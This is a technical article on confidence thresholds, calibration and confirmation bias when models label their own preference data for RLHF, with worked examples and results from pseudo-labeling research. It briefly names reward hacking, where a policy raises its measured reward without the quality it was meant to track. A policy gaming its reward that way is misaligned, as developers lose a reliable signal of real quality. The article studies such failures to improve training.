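# Confidence thresholds and confirmation bias in synthetic preference labeling

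## Background: how a model's judgments become preference data

Synthetic preference labeling means having a model, instead of a person, judge which of two responses to a prompt is better, and then training on that judgment. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. RLHF requires many comparisons. Models supply them far more cheaply than people do, but models also make mistakes, and a model trained on mistaken labels can learn those mistakes. One common safeguard is to keep only the comparisons in which the judging model is most confident. How well this works depends on where the confidence figure comes from.

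### One pair and its labeler

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which is marked as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models. In the example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers only "Jacob Zuma", which is out of date. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political offices change hands, so the user should check a recent source. The human annotator preferred GPT-4's answer (response A) to Flan-T5-XXL's (response B).

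In PRISM the two responses come from different models. The standard recipe takes both from the model that the developer is about to train, and some developers mix the two approaches. In synthetic labeling, a model called the labeler then gives the verdict. This verdict is a pseudo-label, a model-assigned label that serves as a training target.

Several kinds of model can judge which of two responses is better. A reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. It scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins. A prompted language model needs no special training. The developer shows it the prompt and both responses, marked (A) and (B), perhaps with some written principles to apply, and asks which is better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF, used this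 method. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares the survey's title, explains that with earlier models the verdict could be whichever letter had the higher probability as the next token, while judges now more commonly write out their reasoning first. The letter probabilities can also serve as a measure of confidence. They are harder to interpret when the judge reasons first, because the final letter mostly follows from that reasoning, so a developer may do better to sample the judgment several times and count votes.

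The labeler can also be the model in training. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) first trained general-purpose language models to predict preferences, using a small set of labeled pairs. Each model then labeled the remaining pairs, trained on the labels it was most confident in, and repeated the cycle.

### Why developers replace human labels

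The main reason to use a model's labels instead of human ones is price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. For 60,000 pairs, that is at least $60,000 for human labels and less than $600 for the model's. The gap was narrower in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the labeling model.

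Most of the popular datasets for preference training are now synthetic, according to Lambert. Some are labeled without a model judging the responses. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the "better" responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "worse" ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. The label depends on which model wrote the response, so there is no confidence to threshold. Some researchers still send the hardest pairs to people and the rest to a model, and companies still treat good human data as a competitive advantage.

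Synthetic labels differ from human ones in the kind of error they contain. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic data is the opposite. Noise is random error, unrelated to any feature of the responses, as when an annotator misreads a question or clicks the wrong button. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong in this way, the other 800 still identify the better response across every kind of pair, and with enough data the mistakes tend to average out. Bias is systematic error, in which some feature of the responses misleads the labeler in the same direction each time. Length is the best-known example, and language models used as judges also tend to favor text that resembles their own. If the 200 wrong labels all fall on pairs where the worse response is longer, a model trained on this data learns that longer is better, and ten times as much data from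 the same labeler reinforces that error.

The South African pair shows how hard such an error can be to spot. Response A is both correct and much longer, so a labeler that rewards only length would get this pair right.

### From scores to confidence

Suppose the labeler is a reward model, and that it scores response A at 3.5 and response B at 1.5. The usual way to turn the scores into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

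P(A is preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a high score for one response says nothing about confidence. The difference is the reward margin, and here it is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that A is better.

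Confidence is the probability that the labeler gives to the response it picks. It runs from 0.5 to 1 because the labeler picks whichever of the two responses it gives the higher probability. A confidence threshold is a cutoff below which the developer leaves a pair out of training, and the remaining pairs form the retained set. Inverting the sigmoid converts a threshold c into a minimum margin of ln(c / (1 − c)). The South African pair passes at a threshold of 0.8, the value He and colleagues used, which requires a margin of ln 4 (about 1.39), but not at 0.95, which requires ln 19 (about 2.94).

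### Training on the label

A pair in the retained set can train a reward model. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. With a margin of 2 in favor of the chosen response, the loss is 0.13. If the label were reversed, the loss would be 2.13, and training would push the scores strongly toward the opposite order. With hard labels, which He and colleagues used, the target records only which response was preferred, so a pair retained at 0.88 confidence trains the model exactly as it would if the confidence were 0.99 or a person had checked the label.

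The developer then trains the policy, the language model that will produce the responses, to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that for any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form:

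π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. With A as the labeled winner, what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

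loss = −log σ( β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) )

The expression inside the sigmoid is again a reward margin, so a policy and its starting model together define an implicit reward model. A developer can use it as a labeler without building anything else.

The DPO loss also determines how much a wrong label affects training. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's update is weighted by the sigmoid of the policy's margin against the label. If the policy orders a pair as labeled by a margin of 2, the weight is 0.12, and reversing the label raises it to 0.88. A wrong label from an outside labeler therefore gets the most weight on pairs that the policy had ordered correctly by a wide margin.

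When a model is trained on its own labels, the wrong ones agree with what it already computes, so nothing corrects them. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe the result in image classifiers. Training on incorrect predictions raises the model's confidence in them and makes the model resistant to later change. They call this confirmation bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to seek out, interpret and remember information in ways that support what they already believe. In pseudo-labeling, the bias arises because the model's earlier output becomes its next training target, not because the model looks for evidence that agrees with it.

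### When a confidence of 0.9 means 90%

A labeler must be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, for a threshold of 0.8 to imply that at least 80% of the retained labels are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard illustration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. They also found that neural networks often fail to meet this standard. On one image-classification task, a five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while a more accurate 110-layer network's average confidence was far above its accuracy. For preference pairs, "right" usually means agreeing with a held-out human label, which can itself be mistaken.

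The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a labeler judges 200 pairs. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.1. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right, which leaves no gap. Each bin holds half the pairs, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

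Averaging the gap over all pairs can understate the error in the pairs used for training. Here the average is 0.05, but a threshold of 0.8 keeps only the 0.9 pairs, where the gap is 0.1, so the developer trains on twenty wrong labels instead of the expected ten.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. It differs from calibration. A labeler that reports 0.7 on every pair and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, yet no threshold can separate its good labels from its bad ones. Developers can often repair calibration after training. Temperature scaling, a standard method, divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change accuracy. For preference pairs, it also preserves the ranking by confidence, but it changes which pairs clear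 a fixed cutoff. Halving every margin, for example, lowers the South African pair from 0.88 to 0.73, below a threshold of 0.8.

### Two reasons for doubt

A labeler can have low confidence for two reasons. The two responses may be about equally good, and careful readers would split evenly between them. A probability near 0.5 is then correct, and more training data will not change it. Statisticians call this randomness in the label aleatoric uncertainty. Alternatively, one response may be clearly better, but the subject or style is rare in the labeler's training data. Statisticians call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, and more labeled examples would resolve it.

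A single reward margin does not show whether two responses are nearly tied or the reward model is unfamiliar with that kind of pair. A near tie, judged well, gives a margin close to zero, but the margin for a pair unlike anything in the training data may happen to be large. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty from unfamiliarity, therefore puts a range around each score. One common way to do this is to train several scoring layers on the same data and measure how much their scores differ.

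Suppose that response A scores 3.5 and response B scores 1.5, as before, and that each score could plausibly be off by 0.1 in either direction. The margin then lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the probability that A is better lies between 0.86 and 0.90. If each score could be off by 1, the margin lies between 0 and 4, and the probability between 0.50 and 0.98. The sigmoid of the central margin is 0.88 in both cases. A threshold of 0.8 on this sigmoid value removes near ties, but it keeps an unfamiliar pair whenever the labeler guesses a large margin.

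Whether confidence can serve as a filter is thus partly an empirical question, which depends on several narrower ones. How does a model that trains on its own labels become surer of its errors, and how much does a threshold slow this down? What else does the threshold discard along with the mistakes? Can deliberate noise or better calibration help where a cutoff does not? Does a reward model's confidence track its accuracy closely enough on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts? And when confident errors pass the threshold, how much do they add to reward hacking, in which a policy's measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to track does not?

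## How training on its own labels makes a model surer of its errors

Confirmation bias already appears in the arithmetic of a single preference pair. Take a reward model that labels a pair and then trains on its own verdict. Let z be the reward margin in favor of the response it picked (also called the logit gap), and p = σ(z) its confidence. With a hard label, which counts the winner as certain, the loss is −log p. The slope of this loss with respect to z is −(1 − p), so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

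z_new = z + η(1 − p)

The true answer appears nowhere in this formula. The margin grows by the same amount whether the verdict is right or wrong.

Suppose the model picks the worse response with a confidence of 0.60, which corresponds to a margin of 0.41. With a learning rate of 1, the first step adds 0.40 to the margin, and confidence rises to 0.69. The next three steps raise it to 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83. The steps shrink as confidence approaches 1, but each one still makes the model more confident in the worse response.

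The error also becomes harder to undo. Each training step on a human label that contradicts the verdict lowers the margin by ηp. At a confidence of 0.60, one such step reverses the verdict, but after the four steps of self-training, it takes three.

### Soft labels and the pressure toward certainty

A soft label keeps a probability q as the target for the picked response, so the slope becomes p − q. When q is the model's current output p, the slope is zero and the pair has no effect on the model. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes this point and concludes that self-training needs sharper labels to change the model at all. In one of its experiments, a classifier adapted step by step to handwritten digits rotated by increasing angles reached 83.8% accuracy with hard labels and 44.1% with soft ones.

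In practice soft labels do change a model, because developers usually compute them at an earlier point in training or otherwise push the model toward certainty. The best-known method of adding such a push predates pseudo-labeling in deep networks. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) proposed training on labeled examples as usual while lowering the entropy of the predictions on unlabeled ones. Entropy measures how spread out probabilities are. For a preference pair it is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at certainty. With weight λ on the entropy term, each step adds ηλ · z · p(1 − p) to the margin, which widens it in whichever direction it already leans.

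This makes sense if the classes are well separated, so that few examples belong near the boundary. Grandvalet and Bengio tested the assumption on artificial data and found that unlabeled examples helped most when the classes barely overlapped. They also built a case in which the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster. There the method did about as well as training on the labeled data alone, because cross-validation had set λ close to zero. Self-training corresponds to fixing λ at 1, so it can't be lowered when the assumption fails. Preference data may well contain many near ties, and it is a mistake to push the model toward certainty on those.

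*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought the idea to deep networks and gave the technique its name. At every weight update, the network used its most probable class for each unlabeled image as a hard label. These labels had zero weight during the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and their weight then rose steadily until epoch 600. With 600 labeled images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error from 8.57% to 5.03%. The average entropy of predictions on test images fell from 0.032 to 0.011, and Lee argued that the method is in effect entropy minimization. Certainty and accuracy rose together here, but training raises certainty directly, while accuracy improves only if most of the labels are right.

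### How one pair moves another

The arithmetic above treats the margin as a number that training can adjust directly. A real model adjusts its weights, which all pairs share. A step on pair i moves the weights by η(1 − p_i)∇z_i, where ∇z_i lists how sensitive that pair's margin is to each weight. To a first approximation, the margin of another pair j then changes by

Δz_j ≈ η(1 − p_i) · k(i, j), where k(i, j) = ∇z_j · ∇z_i

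The factor k is large when the two margins depend on the same weights in the same way. The single-pair example assumes that k(i, i) is 1. In *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend Ren and Sutherland's formula for ordinary training to give the general version for image classifiers that train on pseudo-labels. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to the first token of a language model's response.

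Training on the retained pairs can therefore push a wrong label that was excluded over the confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the model gives an excluded pair the wrong label with a confidence of 0.75. The pair's margin is 1.10, and it needs 1.39 to pass. The model then takes one training step on each of ten similar retained pairs, all with a confidence of 0.85 and a k of 0.2. Together, these steps add 10 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.30 to the excluded pair's margin, raising it to 1.40. The next time the model labels the data, the pair enters training with its wrong label.

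Those ten labels could all be correct. In the South African pair, the better response is also much longer, so training on the correct label can still raise the scores of long responses in general. That makes the model surer of its verdict on pairs where it wrongly prefers the longer response.

Cheng and colleagues observed this kind of spillover on MNIST by tracking a network's predictions for an image of a 4 while it trained on another image with a pseudo-label. The probability of "4" rose when the pseudo-label was correct, but when it was wrong, that probability fell and the probability of "7" rose, in small shifts that accumulated over many steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that influence also accumulates in preference training with DPO, where any single rejected response only weakly affects other examples but the combined effect across a dataset is substantial.

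Some developers use a running average of the model's recent weights to assign the labels. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), which covers object detection in unfamiliar settings, notes that averaging slows the drift but does not end the feedback loop, since the labels still come from a biased model and no outside signal corrects them.

### When self-training helps all the same

Training a model on its own labels can also correct its errors, because examples share the same weights. If the model's confident labels are mostly right, training on them may strengthen features that help it label uncertain cases correctly.

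*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which training a model on its own labels must correct some of their errors. Two examples count as neighbors if small changes, such as cropping a photograph, can make them nearly the same. The main condition, called expansion, is that any small group of examples within a class has a neighborhood at least c times as large as the group, where c is greater than 1. Neighbors from different classes must also be rare. If 10% of a class is mislabeled and c is 3, the neighborhood of the mislabeled examples covers at least 30% of the class. Correctly labeled neighbors therefore make up at least 20% of the class, twice the share that is mislabeled. If training also requires the model to give neighbors the same answer, the model does better by correcting the wrong labels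 than by fitting them.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a related theory on film reviews. Their labeler was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. They then trained a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of each review. Among the reviews that the rule had labeled, it was wrong on 11% of the negative ones and the classifier on 4%, while on the positive ones the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the classifier 35%. On reviews that the rule had not labeled, the classifier was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, far better than guessing. (The classifier's figures are the worst of five training runs.) The classifier could therefore label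 reviews that the rule had skipped, but training corrected the rule's mistakes only on negative reviews, which also had the higher measured expansion (0.85 against 0.50).

This classifier could not easily copy the rule, because its representation of a review does not isolate those two words. A classifier that only counted words could have copied every mistake. A model that labels its own data is even more vulnerable, because it agrees with all its hard labels before training starts. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* points out that, unless something restrains the weights, such a model can reduce its loss by multiplying all its scores by a large constant. Like temperature scaling, this leaves every verdict unchanged, but it raises confidence, whereas temperature scaling is usually used to lower it.

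Self-training should remove random errors in preference labels better than systematic ones, because random errors have many correctly labeled similar examples that can correct them. Errors caused by length probably don't, since a reworded version of a long, poor response is usually also long and the labeler will misjudge it in the same way. By Lambert's rule of thumb, the errors in synthetic labels are mostly systematic.

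### Arazo's measurements on CIFAR-10

Arazo and colleagues provided the first clear measurement of the bias in deep networks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and hid all but 500 or 4,000 of the training labels. They trained a 13-layer network on the labeled images for ten epochs. After that, they stored the network's predicted probabilities for the unlabeled images during each epoch and used them as soft labels in the next.

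Soft labels worked better than hard ones here, the reverse of the result with rotated digits. The difference may come from two extra terms in the loss, one of which discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class. The other lowered the entropy of each prediction, so the soft labels still sharpened, but more gently than hard ones. With the weight of 0.4 that Arazo and colleagues chose, such a term would add about 0.04 to the margin of a preference pair at 0.60, a tenth of what a hard label adds. In their best setup for 500 labels without further regularization, the error was 13.68% at a weight of 0.4, but 23.50% at 0.1 and 25.92% at 2.

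They then tested two countermeasures. One was mixup, which *mixup* (2017) had introduced for ordinary supervised training. It trains a network on blends of two examples and their labels. For instance, an image blended from 70% cat and 30% truck is labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. The training targets are therefore rarely completely certain, and the network learns to change its predictions gradually between examples. Words are harder to average than pixels, so a text version has to blend the model's internal representations instead.

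The other countermeasure was to set a minimum number of human-labeled images in every batch, the group of examples used for each weight update. With 500 human-labeled images and batches of 100, an average batch contains about one of them, and the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. Arazo and colleagues raised this to 16 per batch by repeating the human-labeled images more often. The errors on held-out validation images were as follows.

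| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labeling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, naive pseudo-labeling seems to have been worse than ignoring the unlabeled images. A network trained only on the 500 labeled images had an error of 43.64%, although this was measured on the test set and the network was trained with more varied image distortions. With 4,000 labels, pseudo-labeling clearly helped, since the network trained only on labeled images had an error of 19.26%.

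When labels were scarce, mixup and repeating labeled images reduced error far more together than apart. A plausible reason is that mixup limits how sure the network becomes of a mistake, while only the true labels can correct it. More repetition did not always help, and with 64 labeled images per batch the error rose again to 19.40%.

To see the bias itself, Arazo and colleagues measured how certain the network was when it was wrong. For every misclassified image they took the average of −log(probability) over all ten classes, and then averaged the results across images:

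r = −(1/M) Σ_images (1/10) Σ_classes log(probability of the class)

Here M is the number of misclassified images. If the network spreads its probability evenly, r is ln 10, or 2.30. If it gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, r is 4.15. Under naive pseudo-labeling, r climbed steeply during training, and mixup kept it much lower. With 500 labels, adding the minimum number of labeled images to mixup reduced r only slightly more but cut the error by more than half. Because r covers only the wrong predictions, it doesn't measure how many there are, and the true labels evidently helped mainly by preventing errors.

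These results depend on the network. With both countermeasures and 500 labels, Wide ResNet-28-2, a smaller network, still had an error of 29.50%, because it fitted wrong pseudo-labels and failed to learn the labeled images properly. Randomly switching off a tenth of its units during training and distorting the image colors reduced the error to 10.94%. All the experiments used datasets with about the same number of images in each class, which is rare in real data.

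### What later work confirmed and revised

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) confirmed in *Training from a Better Start Point* that scarce labels make the bias worse, and found that the change can be abrupt. They trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, using FlexMatch, a method with adjustable confidence thresholds. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. Most of the damage came early, and the network corrected few of its remaining errors after the first 25 of 200 training iterations. Briefly mixing in better pseudo-labels helped most at the very start of training.

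A threshold may even contribute to the problem in this early phase. Zhu, Ke and Lau (2023), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that a fixed cutoff of 0.95 rejects almost every pseudo-label at first, so the network overfits its few true labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, test loss rose between roughly epochs 20 and 40 while the loss on labeled images kept falling. The network's later pseudo-labels then reflect whatever it learned from those few examples.

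*Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) reports that errors in pseudo-labels favor some classes at the expense of others, and *ProMix* (2022) notes that this happens even when the training data are balanced. More unlabeled data will not necessarily fix the problem. In *Don't fear the unlabelled*, Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022) point out that most methods of this type minimize a biased estimate of the true error, and that the bias remains however large the dataset is. Their corrected versions of these methods produced better-calibrated models.

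Several methods try to keep a model from reinforcing its own labeling errors. In *ProMix*, the output layer that assigns pseudo-labels never trains on them. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) describes other methods that start each round with a newly initialized model, so that inflated margins do not carry over directly.

True labels remain the most direct remedy, and it matters which examples receive them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of training collapse in language models that learn from their own answers. Given a limited budget, it recommends buying true labels for the examples where the right answer would change the training signal most. Training on those true labels alone still produced strong gains.

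Pseudo-labels can also be accurate and still add little. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), between 94.6% and 97.7% of the pseudo-labels that passed a threshold of 0.95 were correct, but training on them brought no consistent gain over the same number of additional updates on true labels. The single-pair formula may partly explain this. At a confidence of 0.95 or more, a hard label moves the margin by at most a twentieth of the learning rate, so the labels most likely to be correct change the model least.

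## What a confidence threshold keeps and what it discards

A developer who raises the confidence threshold usually gets more accurate labels, but fewer of them. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, define both sides of this trade. Let w_i be the weight of pseudo-label i in training, which under a threshold is either 1 or 0. Then

quantity = Σ w_i / (number of unlabeled examples)

quality = Σ w_i · [label i is correct] / Σ w_i

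where the square bracket equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Under a threshold, quantity is the share of examples in the retained set and quality is that set's accuracy. A developer can count the first but can only estimate the second, because it depends on the true labels.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small network trained to separate two crescents of points, only four of which were labeled. A high fixed threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. A more lenient threshold that adapted during training kept many of these, but about 16% of the pseudo-labels it kept were wrong.

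### A fixed cutoff

The best-known threshold is the 0.95 that Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues set in *FixMatch* (2020), a method for image classification. It also gets around the problem that confident labels barely change the model. The network labels a lightly distorted copy of each image, for example one shifted slightly to the side. If its confidence reaches the threshold τ, it then trains to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. Over N unlabeled images the loss is

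loss = (1/N) Σ [confidence_i ≥ τ] · (−log P(label_i | heavily distorted image i))

A network might be 97% sure of its label for the lightly altered copy and only 60% sure for the heavily altered one, so it can still learn from the label. The formula divides by N however many labels pass the threshold, so pseudo-labels have little effect early in training, when few of them reach 0.95.

The method needs heavy distortion as well as the threshold. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortion with a light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

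To see what the threshold contributes, they trained the network on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels at each of eight thresholds. The label figures below are from the end of training.

| Threshold | Test error | Wrong among kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40% | 6.4% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.87% | 5.4% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 5.09% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| 0.85 | 5.12% | 4.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.90 | 4.90% | 3.9% | 99.2% |
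| 0.95 | 4.84% | 3.5% | 98.1% |
| 0.97 | 5.00% | 2.3% | 96.4% |
| 0.99 | 5.05% | 2.1% | 92.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 nearly halved the share of wrong labels and cut test error by a quarter. Raising it further to 0.99 made the labels more accurate, but test error rose slightly. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of the labels matters more than their quantity. The results support this for the lowest thresholds, but they don't show which of the higher ones is best. Every row of the table comes from the same 250 labeled images, and test error varied more between different choices of images (a standard deviation of 0.33 points) than between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.99. The best threshold also depends on the task. For ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Sohn and colleagues used 0.7.

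By the end of training, the network's confidence was so high that a cutoff of 0.95 excluded fewer than 2% of the images. Much of the filtering must therefore have happened earlier.

### Why the same cutoff loosens during training

*FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a two-class problem that carries over easily to preference pairs. Suppose a labeler summarizes its evidence about a pair as a number, x, which is positive when response A looks better. x follows a bell curve centered on 1 when A really is better and on −1 when B is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The labeler picks A whenever x is positive and is right 84% of the time. Its reward margin is βx, where β grows as training makes the model more confident.

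A pair passes the threshold if x is at least m = ln(τ / (1 − τ)) / β away from zero. The formula of Wang and colleagues then becomes

share kept = Φ(1 − m) + Φ(−1 − m)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The left-hand term counts correct labels and the right-hand term wrong ones.

A fixed threshold of 0.95 is too strict when β is 1 and too lenient when β is 8. Changing β changes the labeler's confidence but not its labels, so its overall accuracy stays at 84%. When β is 1, the labeler is underconfident, and only 3% of pairs pass the threshold, nearly all with correct labels. When β is 2, its confidence is exactly calibrated, and 33% of pairs pass, 98% of them with correct labels. When β is 8, 82% of pairs pass, but only 90% of those have correct labels.

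Wang and colleagues therefore let the cutoff follow the model's average confidence. It starts at 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and after each batch it becomes

τ_new = λ · τ_old + (1 − λ) · (average confidence in the batch)

where λ is a number close to 1 that makes the cutoff change slowly. The cutoff is low while the model is unsure and rises with its confidence. FreeMatch then multiplies it, for each class, by the average probability the model gives that class, divided by the highest such average. A class that the model rarely predicts gets a lower cutoff.

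The idea of a separate cutoff for each class comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*. They count n_c, the number of unlabeled images that the model assigns to class c with a confidence above 0.95, and treat a low count as a sign that the class is hard to learn. With r = n_c / (largest count of any class), the cutoff is

τ_c = 0.95 · r / (2 − r)

If the best-learned class has 1,000 confident images and another has 500, r is 0.5 and the cutoff for the weaker class drops to 0.32. Hard classes then get training data much earlier. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch reached 94.29% accuracy after 200,000 updates, while FixMatch was at 56.35% at that point and still did poorly on half the classes.

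Class-specific cutoffs have no direct counterpart for preference pairs. The two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second is better", and shuffling the order of the responses makes them equally common and equally hard to label. A cutoff of 0.32 would filter nothing, since a labeler's confidence in the response it prefers is never below 0.5. The closest equivalent would be a separate cutoff for each type of prompt, such as coding or creative writing.

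### Weights in place of a cutoff

A threshold treats a label at 0.949 as worthless and one at 0.951 as fully reliable. Chen and colleagues replace this step with a gradual decline. Their method tracks the mean μ and the variance σ² of the model's recent confidence values and gives each label the weight

w = 1 if confidence ≥ μ

w = exp(−(confidence − μ)² / (2σ²)) otherwise

Zhu and colleagues also use weights. They fit two overlapping curves to the distribution of confidence values, assume that the curve with the higher average represents the correct labels, and weight each label by its probability of belonging to that curve. Adding this weighting to FixMatch cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels from 13.81% to 7.46%.

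Chen and colleagues compared their method with FixMatch and FlexMatch on several datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Their test errors were:

| Dataset and labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% | 4.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 4.21% | 4.19% | 4.04% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% | 37.10% |
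| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 22.20% | 21.90% | 22.03% |
| SVHN, 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% | 2.33% |
| AG News, 40 | 17.10% | 15.49% | 12.68% |

The choice of rule matters most when true labels are scarce. With thousands of labels, the three methods perform almost equally well. FreeMatch shows the same pattern. Its largest reported gain over FlexMatch, 13.59 points, is on STL-10, another image set, with four labels per class. Not all of that gain comes from the cutoff, because FreeMatch also adds a loss term that encourages varied predictions.

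FlexMatch did worse than a fixed cutoff on SVHN, where some digits are much rarer than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a rare digit never gets many confident predictions, however well the network has learned it. Its cutoff therefore stays low, and wrong labels pass it throughout training. A developer who set cutoffs by type of prompt could run into the same problem, because some types are much rarer than others.

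### When the wrong labels are the confident ones

All of these rules assume that more confident labels are more likely to be right. In the following constructed set of 10,000 preference pairs, this assumption is false for one group because some feature of the responses misleads the labeler.

| Group | Pairs | Confidence | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 4,000 | 0.9 | 90% | 400 |
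| Close pairs | 4,000 | 0.6 | 60% | 1,600 |
| Pairs with the misleading feature | 2,000 | 0.9 | 30% | 1,400 |

Without a filter, 3,400 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, an error rate of 34%. A threshold of 0.8 discards the 4,000 close pairs and keeps the other 6,000, of which 1,800 are mislabeled. The error rate falls only to 30%, and the filter discards 2,400 correct labels.

The misleading feature caused 1,400 of the original 3,400 errors, or 41%. After filtering, it causes 1,400 of the remaining 1,800, or 78%. The filter has removed the errors most likely to be random and left mostly systematic ones. It has also increased the share of training pairs with the misleading feature from a fifth to a third.

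Gradual weights do not help. The mean confidence is 0.78 and the variance is 0.0216, so the SoftMatch formula gives the close pairs a weight of 0.47 and all the others a weight of 1. The weighted error rate is 32%, and the feature accounts for 55% of that error. The method of Zhu and colleagues would classify the misled pairs as probably correct, because they have the same higher confidence value as the clear pairs.

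This labeler is also miscalibrated. Of its 6,000 labels at 0.9, only 4,200 (70%) are right. These labels make up 60% of the total, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With enough human labels to detect this, the developer can map 0.9 to 0.7 and leave 0.6 alone, which brings the calibration error to zero. But the clear pairs and the misled pairs now both have a confidence of 0.7, so the developer still can't tell them apart. Recalibration has corrected the average confidence, but it hasn't improved the discrimination that a filter needs.

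### A fixed cutoff or the top N%

After recalibration, a fixed cutoff of 0.8 discards every pair and leaves the developer with no training data. That is the right outcome if the developer needs labels that are at least 80% accurate, because confidence alone can't identify any set of pairs that meets this standard.

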